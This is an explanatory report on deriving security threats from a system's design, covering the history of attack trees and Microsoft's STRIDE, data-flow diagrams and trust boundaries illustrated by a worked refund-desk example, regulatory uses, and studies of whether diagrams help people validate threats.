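# Attack trees, STRIDE and other ways of deriving threats from a system's design

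## What it means to derive threats from a design

Threat modeling is the organised search for what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Engineers do it for software, networks, cars and medical devices, ideally while the system is still mostly on paper and easy to change. One family of methods starts from a description of the system's parts, the data that moves between them, and who controls what. Analysts use this description to list the ways the system could come to harm. The list is a design-derived enumeration, meaning that its threats come from the description and not from records of past attacks.

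The two best-known methods of deriving threats from a design work in opposite directions. An attack tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps that would achieve it below, so the analyst starts with a harm and works back to the parts of the system. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is a set of six kinds of threat, including spoofing and elevation of privilege. The analyst starts with the parts of the system and asks which of the six could affect each one.

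### Threat, vulnerability and attack

Security people use the word "threat" loosely. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), written for Microsoft's product teams, distinguishes between "threat", "vulnerability" and "attack", which are often confused in everyday speech. It defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources, such as its files or the data travelling over its network. A vulnerability is an unfortunate characteristic of the system that makes it possible for a threat to occur. An attack is an action that a malicious intruder takes to make a threat occur by exploiting vulnerabilities.

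One of their examples, expanded slightly, shows the difference between a threat, a vulnerability and an attack. A customer's computer sends a bank's server an instruction to debit an account. The threat is that the server debits the account again when the customer didn't ask for it. The vulnerability is that the server does no sequence checking, so it cannot distinguish a new instruction from a copy of an old one. The attack is that an eavesdropper records the exchange and sends it again.

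Suppose the bank numbers its messages. This removes the vulnerability and the replay fails, but the threat remains, because a thief with the customer's password could still cause a debit that the customer never wanted. A threat can persist after any particular weakness is fixed, so it makes sense to list threats first. In Kohnfelder and Garg's process, the team first identifies threats from the product's design, then looks for vulnerabilities in the implementation, then closes the gaps.

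Design and implementation are less cleanly separated than that order suggests. Some of the vulnerabilities in their article are coding errors, such as buffer overflows (a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data), which nobody can find in a drawing of the system. Others are design decisions. For example, a logon protocol that sends passwords unencrypted is vulnerable before anyone writes code, and a careful reader can spot the flaw in the design. A design review therefore yields threats and some of the vulnerabilities.

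The words "or otherwise" matter too. A user who deletes a sensitive file by mistake has realised a threat without attacking anything.

Shostack, who then ran Microsoft's threat modeling process, noted in his 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that people use "threat" both for the person attacking a system and for the thing that might go wrong. "Threat model" also has two meanings. Someone who asks "what's your threat model?" usually wants to know which attackers the designers meant to withstand, while someone who asks to see the threat model wants the document containing the analysis. This report uses "threat" only for the thing that might go wrong.

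### Three places to start a list

A system's design is one source for a list of threats. To begin, the analyst needs only a description of the system accurate enough to show its parts and the connections between them. The attacks on the list need not be feasible yet. For example, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998), a patent on attack-tree software, describes an attack that depends on swapping a company's backup tapes for doctored ones. The analyst can work out that whole branch of the tree while the swap is still impossible, and have it ready if the swap becomes possible.

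A second source of threats is the record of past intrusions. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists tactics and techniques that investigators have observed in intrusions. An analyst who starts there goes through the techniques one by one and asks which would work against the system. The catalogue includes a technique only if intruders have used it, somebody has noticed and investigated the intrusion, and the findings have reached MITRE.

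The third source is a formal statement of what the attacker can do. The classic example, from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao (1983), is a network attacker who can read, block, alter and forge any message but cannot break the encryption. Given a protocol in precise notation, a researcher or a program can then try to prove that no sequence of such moves defeats it. The method is demanding because it requires an exact specification of the protocol and an exact statement of the property it should have. In his patent, Schneier complains that tools of this type examine a protocol in its ideal mathematical state, while an attack tree covers the entire system as people install and use it. He was promoting attack trees as the alternative, but the contrast is fair, since a proof that a banking protocol resists every Dolev–Yao attacker does not rule out an attack that relies on bribing a clerk.

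A new system has a design but no record of attacks, because it has not been built yet. Records from older systems help to the extent that the new one resembles them, which is hard to judge in advance. A formal proof usually has to wait until the protocols are settled in detail. For the first weeks or months, then, the design may be the only basis for identifying threats, and this is also when changes are easiest to make.

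Methods that derive threats from a drawing of the system can still rely on knowledge of past vulnerabilities. In the version of STRIDE that Microsoft was using by 2008, the analyst checks each type of part against only some of the six categories. Shostack reported that this assignment came from an unpublished analysis by two colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, of entries in CVE (the public list of known software vulnerabilities) and cases from Microsoft's own security response centre. He did not claim that it applied universally, and said that it concentrated on the kind of problem for which Microsoft issues updates.

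### From fault trees to STRIDE

The tree is the oldest of these methods, and it came from reliability engineering. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile, and reliability engineers have used them since. A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top, such as an accidental launch, and below it the combinations of component failures that could cause it, with AND where several failures must occur together and OR where any one is enough.

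*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a 2014 survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, credits Weiss with applying the idea to attacks in 1991, under the name "threat logic trees", and calls these the first graphical technique for modeling attacks. The survey reproduces his first tree, whose goal is to obtain administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. The steps below it include breaking into the computer centre, corrupting the operator, looking over the administrator's shoulder and getting hold of the password file. Several of these steps don't involve software. The bottom events in a fault tree occur because components fail, with a frequency that an engineer can measure, whereas those in an attack tree occur because an attacker considers the options and picks one.

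Edward Amoroso's textbook *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology* followed in 1994 with what he called threat trees. The idea may have been circulating out of public view before that. *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by the attack-tree software vendor Amenaza, reports Amoroso as confirming that he first met attack trees on a project with colleagues from the defence and intelligence communities. This is a recollection relayed by a vendor, but the next publication on the subject is consistent with it. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) came from the US National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Schneier's firm Counterpane. According to Amenaza, the research began in a working group that the National Security Agency sponsored.

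In Salter and colleagues' procedure, the analyst first describes the adversaries by their resources, access to the system and tolerance for risk. The analyst then lists the system's vulnerabilities across its whole life cycle and compares the two to see whether an actual threat exists. A weakness that no plausible adversary could or would use needs no countermeasure. Salter and colleagues thus put the vulnerability before the threat, the reverse of Kohnfelder and Garg's order, and count a vulnerability as a threat only once there is an adversary who could and would use it.

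The reasoning was economic. Saydjari presented the paper at a workshop in September 1998, and Zurko reports in *NSPW '98*, her account of the workshop, that he urged the audience to find and strengthen the weakest link, where the adversary has the least work to do. Kohnfelder and Garg gave much the same reason for threat analysis half a year later.

The name "attack tree" is probably older than the 1998 workshop paper to which Kordy and colleagues trace it. They remark that people often credit Schneier alone for the name. He filed his patent application on 23 December 1996, nearly two years before the workshop, and the description in the granted patent uses the term freely, though someone could have reworded it between filing and grant.

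Schneier (1999) made the method famous with *Attack Trees*, an article in the December issue of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that explained it to readers outside intelligence agencies. He began by complaining that "security" means little until one has asked "Secure from whom?" and for how long. He used the tree to force an answer, since analysts must combine it with knowledge of the attackers' skill, money and willingness to go to jail before deciding which branches to worry about. By 2014, Kordy and colleagues had counted more than 30 approaches to modeling attacks and defences with trees and related diagrams, most of them extensions of Weiss's work.

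STRIDE was developed separately, inside Microsoft. Kohnfelder and Garg's article, dated 1 April 1999, appeared in the company's internal journal, *Interface*. Outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, and an early version of Shostack's 2008 paper credited it to the wrong authors. Weiss's trees had given the search for threats a structure eight years before the article, and Salter and colleagues had a step-by-step procedure in 1998. Shostack therefore overstated the case in Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE* when he called STRIDE revolutionary for being the first work to structure that search. Its intended user does seem new. The earlier methods relied on an analyst who could already think of attacks, while Kohnfelder and Garg offered every product team a ready-made set of categories to help find them.

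Microsoft kept revising the procedure around those categories in a series of books between 2001 and 2006. It also made the procedure part of its Security Development Lifecycle, the set of processes it applied to all products with significant security or privacy risks. Microsoft required threat models of all new features and of the product as a whole. At that scale, most of the people doing the work were not security specialists. Shostack thought it reasonable to assume that most practitioners had received at most two hours of threat modeling training in the previous few years. The 2006 book on the Lifecycle described a nine-step method. By 2008 the method had four steps: draw the system, enumerate the threats, mitigate them, and validate the result.

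### Assets, attackers or software

The same 2008 paper contains a distinction, very common in this literature, between threat modeling centred on assets, on attackers and on software.

An asset-centred analysis starts with what is worth protecting, such as customer records or money in an account, and often ranks the risks to each item. An attacker-centred analysis starts with who might attack, and sometimes estimates their resources, capabilities and motives. Shostack saw that this was impractical for a company like Microsoft, because a product used in homes, banks and ministries faces different attackers in each, and its makers cannot estimate them all. He also found that many engineers got no help from being told to "think like an attacker", and compared it to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. Software-centred analysis avoids the problem by starting with the software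 the engineers are building, which they already know.

STRIDE, as Microsoft came to practise it, is software-centred. Attack trees are harder to classify. The root of the tree is an attacker's goal, and Schneier wanted to prune the tree using facts about attackers, but the branches come from knowledge of how the system works. Shostack described trade-offs between these approaches and did not think any of them was the correct one. He claimed only that Microsoft's method was useful for the problems Microsoft had.

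In later writing he put the whole activity into four questions, which have since become the usual way to explain it:

- What are we working on?
- What can go wrong?
- What are we going to do about it?
- Did we do a good job?

The four questions correspond closely to the four steps of 2008. Attack trees and STRIDE are tools for the second question, and they depend heavily on the answer to the first, because nobody will ask about a part that nobody drew. Teams find the fourth question easiest to skip. In 2008 Shostack listed it among the open research problems, since Microsoft was producing many threat models and it was not obvious what to measure to tell a good one from a bad one.

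### Where rules and standards call for it

Threat modeling has since moved from company policy into regulation, though mostly as a recommendation. The US Food and Drug Administration issued its current guidance for medical devices, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. The agency lists threat modeling first among the security risk management activities for which it offers recommendations. It describes the purpose of security risk management as exposing how threats, through vulnerabilities, can lead to patient harm, wording close to the 1999 definitions.

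None of this binds a manufacturer. FDA explains that "should" in its guidance marks a suggestion, and that companies may use other approaches if those satisfy the law. The relevant law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Anyone who applies to market one must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that it is secure, and failure to do so is a prohibited act. A company could in principle meet that duty without a threat model, but it would have to convince FDA's reviewers in some other way. The amount of security documentation expected also varies with the device. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little, but the same thermometer inside a safety-critical control loop needs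 much more.

The agency also sponsored teaching material, the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices*, which MITRE helped produce and which appeared in November 2021. According to Medtech Insight's *US FDA-Sponsored Cybersecurity Threat Modeling Playbook Tries To Make It Simple*, it too comes down to four simple questions for developers.

ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, calls this activity "threat analysis and risk assessment". Engineers identify the vehicle's assets, work out how those assets could be harmed, trace the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each path is. The standard has no legal force of its own, but in countries that apply United Nations Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system to get a new type of vehicle approved. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE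 21434 to show that they have one.

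## Drawing the system: data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries and assumptions

Microsoft chose the data-flow diagram as the drawing that STRIDE starts from. Programmers used this notation widely in the 1970s and 1980s to plan software. Shostack's reasons were that engineers find it easy to understand and that it follows the data, as many software attacks do.

### The symbols and the refund desk

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. For security work, Microsoft added the trust boundary, a line between parts of the system that run with different privileges or that different parties control. From here on, the worked example is a company's small refund desk.

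| Symbol | Drawn as | Meaning | In the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Rectangle | A person or system outside the designers' control | Customer, clerk, payment provider |
| Process | Circle | Running code | Web front end, refund service |
| Data store | Two parallel lines | Data at rest, such as a file or database | Ticket database, audit log |
| Data flow | One-way arrow | Data moving between two elements | Nine flows |
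| Trust boundary | Dotted line | A change of privilege or control | Three lines, which four flows cross |

A customer asks for a refund through the web front end, which saves the request as a ticket in the ticket database. The refund service reads the ticket and shows it to a clerk, who approves or refuses the refund. The service records the decision in the audit log and, if the clerk approved, instructs the payment provider to send the money.

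| From | To | What moves | Crosses a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Web front end | Refund request | Yes |
| Web front end | Customer | Status of the request | Yes |
| Web front end | Ticket database | New ticket | No |
| Ticket database | Web front end | Stored ticket | No |
| Ticket database | Refund service | Ticket awaiting a decision | Yes |
| Refund service | Clerk | Ticket on the clerk's screen | No |
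| Clerk | Refund service | Approval or refusal | No |
| Refund service | Audit log | Record of the decision | No |
| Refund service | Payment provider | Payment instruction | Yes |

The first boundary separates the customer from the company. The second separates the refund service, the audit log and the clerk from the front end and the ticket database, which hold text that strangers wrote. The third separates the company from the payment provider.

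*Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) lists four mechanical rules that catch careless drawing, all of which the refund desk diagram follows. Every process needs at least one flow in and one flow out, every flow must start or end at a process, no flow may return to the element it left, and each flow must go only one way.

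The refund desk diagram fails a different test, because its audit log has no reader. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft, warns against such "magic" sources and sinks of data. Its first diagram of a system that collects sales figures contained a database that nobody read. A designer might call the reader out of scope, since the customer had never mentioned one, but the article considers this wrong from a security point of view. Somebody must eventually read the refund desk's log, or there would be no reason to keep it, and that person can see every refund the company has made. The proper fix is to draw the reader. The refund desk example keeps the gap because first drafts tend to have one like it.

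### How much to draw

The analyst first decides where the system ends. Hernan and colleagues initially drew the salesperson's side of their system in detail, with the accounting program, its data and the process that sent the files. In the revised diagram they replaced all of it with plain external entities, because an attacker can ignore the company's program and write another. The refund desk diagram likewise omits the browser, and "customer" covers anything a customer might use to send a request. A check in the web page that blocks claims for more than the purchase price gives no protection, because a customer can send the request without the page.

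At the other end, the designers could have stopped at the refund service and treated the payment provider as out of scope. The diagram would then have omitted the instruction that moves the money. Katja Tuma's 2018 thesis, *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, suggests that following a scenario from end to end guides analysts towards the important assets.

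The next decision is how far to break down each process. Shostack reported that a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, not counting trust boundaries. The refund desk diagram has 16. Shostack thought the size depended mainly on the trust boundaries and on how much detail was needed to explain what happens when something crosses one.

More detail doesn't always make a diagram more useful. Abi-Antoun and colleagues showed one diagram to Microsoft security experts, who found it too fine-grained and said a diagram should have around half a dozen nodes. (The refund desk diagram has seven, not counting the flows.) In the diagram the experts saw, the developer had drawn three processes because his code had three layers. Nobody outside the program could reach the connections between those layers, so three processes gave an attacker no more openings than one would, and the team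 merged them.

The same reasoning applies to the refund service. It could be drawn as two processes, one that displays tickets and one that issues payments. Splitting them adds little if both run under the same account with the same permissions, but if only the payment part holds the key that the provider accepts, a boundary runs through the circle and the analyst should split it. Larger systems can have a hierarchy of diagrams, with a process in one expanded into a diagram of its own.

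### Where to put the boundaries

Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective" part of the diagram, partly because analysts use the same dotted line for different things. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) found three meanings in use. A boundary can mark a change of privilege, the area that an outside attacker supposedly cannot reach, or a fact about deployment, such as which machines share a local network.

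The diagram of the refund desk depends on which meaning of "trust boundary" the analyst chooses. The ticket database and the refund service may well be on the same network in the same building. An analyst who uses boundaries to show deployment would draw no line between them, and only three flows would cross a boundary. If boundaries show differences in privilege, the two need a line between them, because the refund service can send money and the tickets contain whatever customers typed.

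The clerk is harder to place. An external entity can be trusted, and the example puts the clerk on the same side of the trust boundary as the refund service. This is defensible for an employee with an account on the company's own system, but it draws attention away from the person who approves the payments. The tool that Abi-Antoun and colleagues built marks flows that cross no boundary as uninteresting and encourages the designer to look for flows that do. With the clerk inside the boundary, the tool would mark the approval as uninteresting.

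Hernan and colleagues discuss whether analysts need to examine data flows inside a trust boundary. A strict theorist would say no, because the analyst has already decided to trust everything there, but a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues recommend spending more effort on the exposed flows without ignoring the others, which seems right, though it leaves the analyst to judge how much effort to spend.

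### Writing down the assumptions

Much of what an analyst needs to know doesn't fit into five symbols. Sion and colleagues list four gaps in the notation:

- It has no precise way to record countermeasures, attackers or trust relations.
- It treats data as a label on an arrow, so the reader can't tell whether two arrows carry the same data, which data is sensitive, or whether a program will execute some of it as code.
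- It has no place for the lower layers that a system relies on, such as the encryption protocol TLS. Writing "(encrypted)" beside an arrow doesn't explain what provides the encryption.
- It leaves out deployment, meaning which machine runs what.

Analysts fill these gaps with security assumptions, which are statements about the system or the attacker that they accept without testing. Sion and colleagues argue that at best analysts write these assumptions down beside the diagram, and at worst they keep them only in their heads. Their position paper does not measure how often each happens, but Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, also report that people leave such assumptions implicit in practice. They collected the assumptions that students made while applying STRIDE and added some from experts.

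Making assumptions is not a mistake in itself. No analysis can question everything, and assumptions keep the job to a manageable size. The developers of SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, publish their threat analysis together with the assumptions it depends on, so that outsiders can dispute them. For the refund desk, a written record might begin like this:

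- The refund service and the audit log run on the same machine.
- Clerks reach the refund service only from the office network.
- The payment provider carries out each instruction exactly as it receives it.

Suppose the first of these is wrong. The analyst considers whether someone could alter a record on its way from the refund service to the audit log. If both are on one machine, the record never crosses a network, and anyone able to interfere with it has already taken over the refund service, so the analyst reasonably leaves the threat off the list. But the operations team has moved all logs to a central server. Each record now travels across the office network, where an insider who profits from a false refund could change it or stop it from arriving. The list omits this threat, and the diagram doesn't show the mistake because it looks the same wherever the log is kept.

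Hernan and colleagues ran into the same uncertainty in their sales example. Their diagram suggested that a database was on the same machine as the process writing to it, but they pointed out that the modeler might have guessed wrong or that nobody had decided yet. If the database was remote, the seemingly safe flow to it would face much the same threats as the one coming in over the internet.

Writing the assumption down gives the operations team something to check before they move the logs, and shows a later reader why the threat is absent. The record works best if each assumption names the element it concerns and a person who can confirm it. When two teams own adjoining parts, Abi-Antoun and colleagues advise them to exchange threat models so that each knows what the other is assuming. Joining systems is a common way to break an assumption. For example, a program that its designers never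 meant to put on the internet may be sound until someone connects it.

### How diagrams go wrong

A diagram drawn by developers records how they think the system works. Abi-Antoun and colleagues tested this on Minesweeper, the small game that came with Windows. The diagram showed the game, its files, the user and the graphics system. It omitted two entry points, the Registry (Windows' database of settings) and Game Explorer (the component that enforces parental controls). Diagrams of larger programs are unlikely to be more complete.

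Diagrams also go out of date. In another case from the same work, somebody found a flaw in an implementation of the Domain Name System, the service that translates internet names into addresses. A security expert then needed to understand the implementation, but its threat model referred to program files that no longer existed.

People are easy to leave out too. Shostack took up Carl Ellison's argument that a full account of a network protocol includes the humans as well as the computers. His example was phishing, where a forged email leads a user to a forged website. He blamed weak authentication of email, websites and users, and said that failing to model people contributes to such problems. He admitted that modeling users was very hard and that nobody had found a good way to help engineers do it. The refund desk includes a clerk, but no administrator who maintains the ticket database and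 could edit a ticket without going through the front end.

### Checking the diagram against the code

Once code exists, software can detect some of these errors. Abi-Antoun and colleagues adapted an existing technique, Reflexion Models, for this purpose. Their tool first extracts the calls between functions from the compiled program, then uses rules to translate them into elements of a diagram. For example, a call to any function whose name begins with "Reg" in a certain Windows library means that the program uses the Registry. A person has to group application-specific functions by hand. The tool then compares the resulting diagram with the developers' diagram. A flow is "convergent" if it appears in both, "divergent" if it appears only in the code, and "absent" if it appears only in the developers' diagram.

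The largest test was on part of an operating system that Microsoft was then developing. The early runs produced 11 convergences, 44 divergences and 30 absences. Most of the mismatches arose because the researchers had grouped the functions without asking the developers, not because the diagram was wrong. After a one-hour meeting with the diagram's author and a few emails with another developer, the researchers had explained every mismatch. Some needed small corrections to the diagram, others needed different groupings, and the rest were harmless differences that they recorded as exceptions.

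In one mismatch, a process saved its settings by launching a separate program, which then wrote to the Registry. This wasn't a security flaw, but the researchers thought the threat model should have mentioned it. In the Domain Name System case, the tool produced a rough diagram in a few minutes. An unexpected flow in the diagram led to a call to a function whose documentation discouraged its use because of security loopholes. The developers agreed to act.

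This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from three programs at one company, and two of the study's three authors were Microsoft employees. The tool also worked mainly from function calls and could not detect data passing through global variables, which several parts of a program can read and write. Two years later, Shostack still listed comparing models with code as an open problem, and noted that C and C++ were especially hard to analyse.

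A tool can also check a diagram without looking at the code. *xDECAF* (Arp, Hüller and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor in which the analyst labels elements and flows and writes constraints on where data may go. The software then searches the diagram for violations. The paper supplies more than 20 example models with the violations the search should find. For the refund desk, a constraint could forbid any payment instruction that does not depend on a clerk's approval. These labels fill one of the gaps that Sion and colleagues identified, because the diagram now records more about the data than its name. The labels don't help if the code does something the diagram omits.

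### Do diagrams help people judge threats?

Researchers have recently started to measure whether all this drawing is worth the time. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) examines a narrow part of the job called threat validation, in which people decide which threats on a list of possible ones are realistic. The paper is a registered report, which sets out an experiment before the main data collection, and it includes a pilot with 41 master's students.

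The students had four and a half hours of training and then worked on two scenarios, one about updating a code repository on GitHub and one about deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Each scenario came with five realistic threats and five fabricated ones. The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups, which received a data-flow diagram, help from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, both, or neither. Each diagram had 26 elements, which made it somewhat larger than the refund desk's.

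| Material | Realistic threats accepted, mean out of 10 | Fabricated threats accepted, mean out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model only | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with a diagram did worse on both measures than students in the matching group without one. Nearly half the threats accepted by the group with both aids were fabricated, against about three in ten for the group with neither. Mbaka and Tuma concluded that the diagram made no major difference. But they report a p-value of 0.048 for realistic threats, which is significant at their own threshold of 0.05 and counts against the diagram. I would not read much into this result or use it to decide whether to draw diagrams, because it is one of several comparisons in a small pilot with students, about half of whom were new to secure design.

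One "fabricated" threat in the answer key has an outsider submitting code to the GitHub repository. It is rejected because owners can set branch protection rules, which block such changes. That reasoning holds only if the owner has turned the rules on, so a student who accepted the threat may simply have assumed they were off.

*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment with 98 students in two countries, again using a mixture of actual and fabricated threats. This time the material included a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between parts of a system in order of time. Adding a data-flow diagram had no significant effect on how well the students judged the threats, although they considered it useful. In a July 2025 talk, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep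 Dive*, Mbaka described performance with and without the data-flow diagram as statistically equivalent. This is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, because an equivalence test checks that any difference falls within a margin the researchers regard as negligible. Either way, students who already have one diagram of a system may gain little from a second.

The same talk reports the results of *Less is more*, which appears to be the completed version of the registered report, with the same four-group design. Extra material did not improve the results, and neither did adding more of it. Participants found certain plain texts, such as the description of the threat, more useful. Mbaka acknowledges as limitations that most of her research relies on students and that the materials, which the researchers wrote, may be biased.

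These results suggest that giving reviewers a diagram doesn't improve their verdicts. They don't settle whether diagrams help people find threats, because every participant started with a finished list of threats. The participants also didn't draw anything themselves. Abi-Antoun and colleagues observed that developers at Microsoft often noticed security flaws in their own subsystem just by having to draw it, but did not count how often this happened.

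## Going through the diagram with STRIDE

Microsoft's teams used to look for threats in a finished diagram by brainstorming. Shostack thought brainstorming might work for experts, but even their lists could be incomplete and hard to repeat. In a post on Microsoft's security blog, Shostack reported that engineers did a lot better with some structure. STRIDE provides that structure with a list of six kinds of threat and a table of which ones to consider for each type of element in the diagram.

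### The six categories

Each category of threat violates a property that a secure system should have. The definitions here follow the chart in Shostack's post.

| Category | Meaning | Property violated | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something else | Authentication | A thief signs in with a clerk's password |
| Tampering | Modifying data or code | Integrity | Somebody raises the amount on a stored ticket |
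| Repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | Non-repudiation | A clerk approves a false refund and says a colleague did it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | Confidentiality | A customer changes the ticket number in a web address and reads a stranger's request |
| Denial of service | Denying service to users or degrading it | Availability | A script files a million requests and fills the ticket database |
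| Elevation of privilege | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | Authorisation | Text in a ticket makes the refund service send a payment that no clerk approved |

Some of these meanings have widened since 1999. Kohnfelder and Garg called the first category "spoofing of user identity", while Shostack's chart also covers pretending to be a website or a program file, so a fake payment provider counts as spoofing. Elevation of privilege originally meant mainly becoming an administrator. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter in a textbook co-written by the person who assembled the acronym, also includes "horizontal" escalation, in which someone reaches another user's information. By that definition, the customer who reads a stranger's ticket has elevated a privilege as well as disclosed information.

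Such overlaps are common. The engineer Larry Osterman warns in a Microsoft blog post, *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism". Kohnfelder and Garg had already noted several overlaps, such as that spoofing can hide who performed an action and that tampering with a log can make the action deniable. In their sales example, Hernan and colleagues considered an attacker who removes a computer from a list and so stops a salesperson from reporting sales. They called this tampering, acknowledged that it could also be denial of service, and told readers not to dwell on the terminology. That is sensible advice for someone searching for threats, because listing a threat under two headings takes a few minutes and may catch something that one heading would have missed.

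Repudiation differs from the other STRIDE categories because denying an action is not itself an attack on the system, as noted in the textbook chapter. The clerk's false approval does the damage, and the denial only makes it harder to prove who was responsible. The usual countermeasures are therefore forms of evidence, such as logs and signatures.

### Fifty-two pairs

In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst goes through every element in the diagram and considers only the categories the table assigns to its type. Hernan and colleagues published the basic table, and Shostack added repudiation for data stores that are logs, because someone who deletes a log can deny what it recorded. For the refund desk, this gives 52 element-category pairs.

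| Element type | Categories to consider | Elements in the refund desk | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Log, in addition | Repudiation | 1 (the audit log, already counted as a store) | 1 |
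| Process | All six | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Total | | 16 | 52 |

Each pair suggests a threat to consider, but many of these threats turn out to be unimportant. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, another post in Osterman's series, shows that even a tiny diagram produces at least 18 threats, and Osterman expected many or most of them not to matter. One was spoofing of the application that calls a software component, which makes no difference if the component treats all callers alike. At the refund desk, denial of service against the status message to the customer is similarly minor, since a customer who hears nothing can phone.

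Over half of the 52 pairs concern data flows. Four of the nine flows cross a trust boundary, and their 12 pairs are a reasonable place to start. Slides by Shostack (2008) required Microsoft's teams to apply STRIDE to at least every element that touches a trust boundary. If this includes the elements at both ends of a crossing flow, the minimum for the refund desk is 31 pairs. That would leave out the clerk, the audit log and the five other flows, one of which carries the clerk's approval. An analyst who stopped there would not consider a clerk who denies having approved a refund. The minimum excludes the clerk because of the earlier decision to draw the clerk on the same side of the boundary as the refund service.

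The table should also be used with caution. Osterman wrote that only a limited set of categories applies to each type of element, as if this were a fact about software. Shostack claimed only that Microsoft tends to see certain threats for each type. Because his colleagues never published the analysis behind the table, outsiders cannot check which cases they counted or how they classified them. An empty cell may mean only that Microsoft rarely had to issue an update for that kind of threat. Shostack warned on his slide of the table that "it may not be the issues you need to worry about", and suggested that other organisations extend the table or replace it with a list suited to their own systems.

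### From a pair to a test

Osterman considered analyzing each pair to be the real work. The team decides what the category would mean for that element, whether it matters, how to change the system and what the testers should check. Three pairs from the refund desk show how this works.

The first threat is that someone could spoof a clerk. The team has recorded an assumption that clerks can reach the refund service only from the office network, so a stolen password should be useless to an outsider. But a warehouse worker who has watched a clerk type the password could sign in as that clerk and approve a refund to himself. The team decides to require a small hardware key as well as the password, both at sign-in and at each approval, so that an unattended computer is not enough either. A tester then tries to approve a refund with the correct password and no key, which should fail. The tester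 also tries to connect from outside the office to check the team's assumption.

An insider with access to the ticket database could tamper with a ticket by changing a refund from 40 to 400 dollars before the clerk sees it. The clerk, who has no other record to compare it with, would approve the larger amount. To prevent this, the front end can attach a message authentication code to each ticket. This is a short value computed from the ticket and a secret key, and nobody can produce a valid one without the key. The refund service recomputes the code and rejects any ticket that doesn't match. The team can test this by editing a ticket directly in the database and confirming that the refund service rejects it. Because the front end holds the key, an attacker who takes it over can still produce valid tickets. The team has to deal with that threat when it applies the six STRIDE categories to the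 front end.

Elevation of privilege is a more dangerous threat in the refund service. If the service builds a command by pasting a ticket's text into it, a customer can write a "reason for refund" that the service executes. Since the service can instruct the payment provider, the injected command could send money without any approval. The team switches to library functions that always pass ticket text as data, and moves the display of tickets into a separate process that has no permission to issue payments. Testers then submit tickets full of hostile text and check that no payment instruction leaves the service. The test covers only the inputs they tried, so the separate process is valuable even if the library functions seem to work.

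### Threat trees as checklists

A prompt such as "tampering with a data flow" helps only someone who knows how people tamper with data flows. Michael Howard and Steve Lipner's *Security Development Lifecycle* (Microsoft Press, 2006) therefore includes twelve threat trees, such as "Tampering with a Data Flow" and "Information Disclosure of a Process". A threat tree has the same form as an attack tree, but it applies to a type of element in any system. The leaves, the most specific steps at the bottom, are possible ways to carry out the threat. Hernan and colleagues recommend turning the leaves into questions.

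They demonstrated this on their own example. They had gone through the flow that carries sales figures to the central server and listed tampering, disclosure and denial of service. They then turned to the tree for tampering with a data flow, where the first question was whether time stamps or counters protected the flow against replay, the attack in the earlier example of the bank debit. They had not covered this in their analysis. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. They may have staged the omission to make the point, but they thought even experienced security people could easily overlook this attack.

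The same question exposes a gap at the refund desk. Suppose the refund service signs the instructions it sends to the payment provider, so that nobody can change the amount on the way. An attacker can still replay a signed instruction, because the copy's signature is also valid. If the provider carries out every instruction exactly as it receives it, as the team had assumed, it pays twice. Numbering the instructions would fix this, as it did at the bank, if the provider refuses any number it has already received. The team can test this by sending the same instruction twice in the provider's test environment.

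The refund desk has all four types of element, so all twelve trees apply, and the team can use the one for tampering with a data flow nine times. When someone discovers a new attack, the team can add it to the trees so that the knowledge isn't lost if an employee leaves. Hernan and colleagues reported that prebuilt trees had been effective at Microsoft in ensuring that known attacks were not overlooked, but they gave no figures.

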